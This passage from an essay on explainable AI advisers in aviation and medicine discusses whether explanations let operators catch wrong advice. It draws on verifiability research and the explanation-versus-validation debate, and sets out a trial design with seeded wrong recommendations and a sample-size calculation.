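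Trust ratings can't show whether operators reject wrong advice. In the experiment reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each received 21 recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. They trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them (374 of 748). People can therefore doubt advice and follow it anyway, which would look like healthy scepticism on a trust questionnaire. The experiment did not vary the explanations, so it did not test whether they help.

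### Explanations that let the crew check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the AI's answer is correct. On this account, most explanations disappoint because describing how the AI reached its answer usually doesn't let the person check it.

In their main example, an AI is asked whether there is a way through a maze and answers "yes". Without an explanation, the person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much easier than solving the maze. With a film review, by contrast, highlighted words of praise don't show that the review is positive, because the writer may have gone on to condemn the film.

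Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments. In 24 of them, the explanation did not let people check the answer. People and AI together failed to beat the better of the two in 21 of these, and in the other three they succeeded even without explanations. In all five cases where the explanation did let people check the answer, such as mazes and trivia questions, people and AI together did better than either alone. The match between checkability and success is impressive, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

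A variation on the maze resembles the diversion problem. Suppose the maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest. Drawing the path to one exit proves that it can be reached, but not that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit.

If an advisory system displays "Divert to Hanover: runway long enough, weather within limits, fuel sufficient", the crew can check that Hanover is usable but not that it is the best choice. A table comparing Hanover with two other airports would let them check more, but checking runway, weather, fuel and traffic for all three would take three minutes at 15 seconds per check. A crew half an hour from the destination can probably spare that time, but a crew handling an engine failure may have to accept the advice or fall back on an airport they already know.

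Even with time to spare, operators can't check every part of an answer. Nobody can confirm, for example, what the weather at Hanover will be in forty minutes. The explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. If the crew find that the runway is dry, they know the stated reason is wrong, but they still have to work out whether to divert.

Safety credit for the crew's checks is also hard to justify when the checks are easy, because a hand-written guard program can do them as well as a pilot and won't get tired or distracted. The crew's check adds most when it uses knowledge the system lacks, such as that traffic was heading for Hanover when Hamburg closed.

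Fok and Weld claim that faithfulness matters little for an isolated decision. If a path through the maze is valid, it doesn't matter whether the AI found it that way. The claim is persuasive for mazes but less so for an adviser that a crew will use for years, because unfaithful reasons given for good advice build trust that the adviser may not deserve. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do.

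They also question whether it is fair to expect the person to catch every error. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, the person should follow it, even on the rare occasions when it is wrong. This creates a tension in the argument for safety credit, because crews have less reason to check the adviser as it becomes more accurate, but the safety analysis still relies on their checks.

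### Should validated performance carry the weight?

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that medicine should stop expecting explanations to justify individual decisions. A heatmap over a lung shows which area influenced the model's output, but not what in that area mattered. The clinician has to guess whether it was an infection, the edge of the heart or a texture no person would notice, and will tend to assume it was whatever a good doctor would have looked at. The explanation is therefore a second uncertain output, added to the model's prediction. They considered thorough validation on varied groups of patients a more direct way to establish that a system is safe. Doctors prescribe paracetamol based on this kind of evidence, although researchers only partly understand how the drug works.

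The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published two years later, supports the point about individual decisions. TCAS II is a long-standing example of the same approach in aviation.

Ghassemi and colleagues still saw a use for explanation methods in finding faults in a model and auditing its behaviour across many cases. McDermid and colleagues, writing as safety engineers in the same year, gave the methods a larger role. They regarded explanations as one contribution to justified confidence in a system, alongside an account of the human decisions behind its data and design. Regulators can use explanations to examine a model before approval, accident investigators to improve it, and patients to challenge a decision. For example, Jia and colleagues used explanations to improve the training data in their ventilator study.

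The main disagreement is over whether operators need an explanation when they are deciding what to do. McDermid and colleagues hold that a clinician who wants to judge a specific prediction before acting needs an explanation of it at that moment. Validation can't meet this need, because a model that is right for 95% of patients may be wrong for this one. The need is real, but the experiments give little reason to think that current explanations meet it. Validation is also harder for diversion advisers than for diagnostic models. Hospitals can compare thousands of diagnoses with what later happened to the patients, whereas diversions are rare and seldom have a single right answer. A diversion adviser would therefore enter service with less evidence of its performance, and its manufacturer would be more tempted to rely on the crew to catch wrong advice.

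### A trial that could justify safety credit

A manufacturer that wants credit for the crew's check would have to show that crews reject more wrong advice with the explanation than without it. Many trials could not show this. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge, so the improvement cannot have come from users rejecting wrong advice.

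The trial therefore needs deliberately wrong advice. The errors should be ones identified in the hazard analysis, such as an outdated weather report, a full alternate airport, or the omission of an important factor. Pilots often disagree about the best airport, so a panel should confirm beforehand that each wrong recommendation is unsafe. The trial should also vary the explanation separately from the advice.

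| Advice | Explanation | What the trial would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | None | How many errors crews catch by themselves |
| Wrong | Faithful, such as "Deciding factor: time of day" | Whether an accurate reason exposes the error |
| Wrong | Misleading, such as real bad weather that did not affect the advice | Whether a convincing reason hides the error |
| Right | Faithful | Whether crews follow good advice more often |
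| Right | Misleading | Whether a bad reason leads crews to reject good advice |

All the crews should have the same weather reports and runway data. Otherwise, the group with explanations might do better simply because it has more facts.

Wrong advice should also be rare in a trial. In the experiments with nurses and used cars, between a quarter and a half of the recommendations were wrong, which would make participants wary. A crew who had seen the adviser succeed fifty times would be less so. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, lists high system accuracy and time pressure among the causes of automation bias. One seeded error late in a long series of good recommendations would be more realistic, but it would make the trial expensive because each crew would supply only one useful result.

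Instructions can also distort the trial's outcome. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been told that the AI could make mistakes later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not been told. Crews in the trial should receive the same training that airlines will give, with no extra hint that errors are coming.

Test participants should also be busy. *MDEF-AI* reports that a high mental load makes people rely more on AI, and *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes the same concern about time pressure and heavy workloads. Reading explanations also takes effort. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), 14 people who worked with an AI agent without explanations scored 125 on average, while 24 who received them scored 114.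 The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.087), but it is a reason to test the tablet with radio calls, checklists and a failing engine rather than in a quiet room.

The main measure should be the share of wrong recommendations that crews reject while there is still time to do something safer. Studies should also measure how often crews make the same mistakes unaided. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Physicians who did not see the suggestion gave the diagnosis that the AI would have suggested in 19 of 47 (40%). Without this second group, all 29 errors would have looked like overreliance.

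Crews could catch every error by rejecting everything, so the trial also has to count how often they reject right advice. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study rejected 50% of wrong recommendations and 16.5% of right ones. If crews rejected advice at the same rates from a system that is wrong once in 1,000 times, then out of 100,000 recommendations they would catch 50 of the 100 wrong ones and reject about 16,500 right ones. Crews would probably reject far fewer of both from such a reliable system, which is another reason to measure the rates under realistic conditions.

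The number of crews depends on the claim. Suppose 40% reject the seeded error without an explanation and the manufacturer expects 60% to do so with one. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

7.84 × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 94 crews

That is feasible for a large manufacturer, but it would only show that the explanation helps. Showing that crews miss no more than 1 wrong recommendation in 100 would take about 300 seeded errors with no misses, by the same rule of three that applies to testing explanations. After a single miss, the display could still be useful, but the manufacturer would need more trials, a weaker claim or an advisory system that relies less on the crew to catch its errors.
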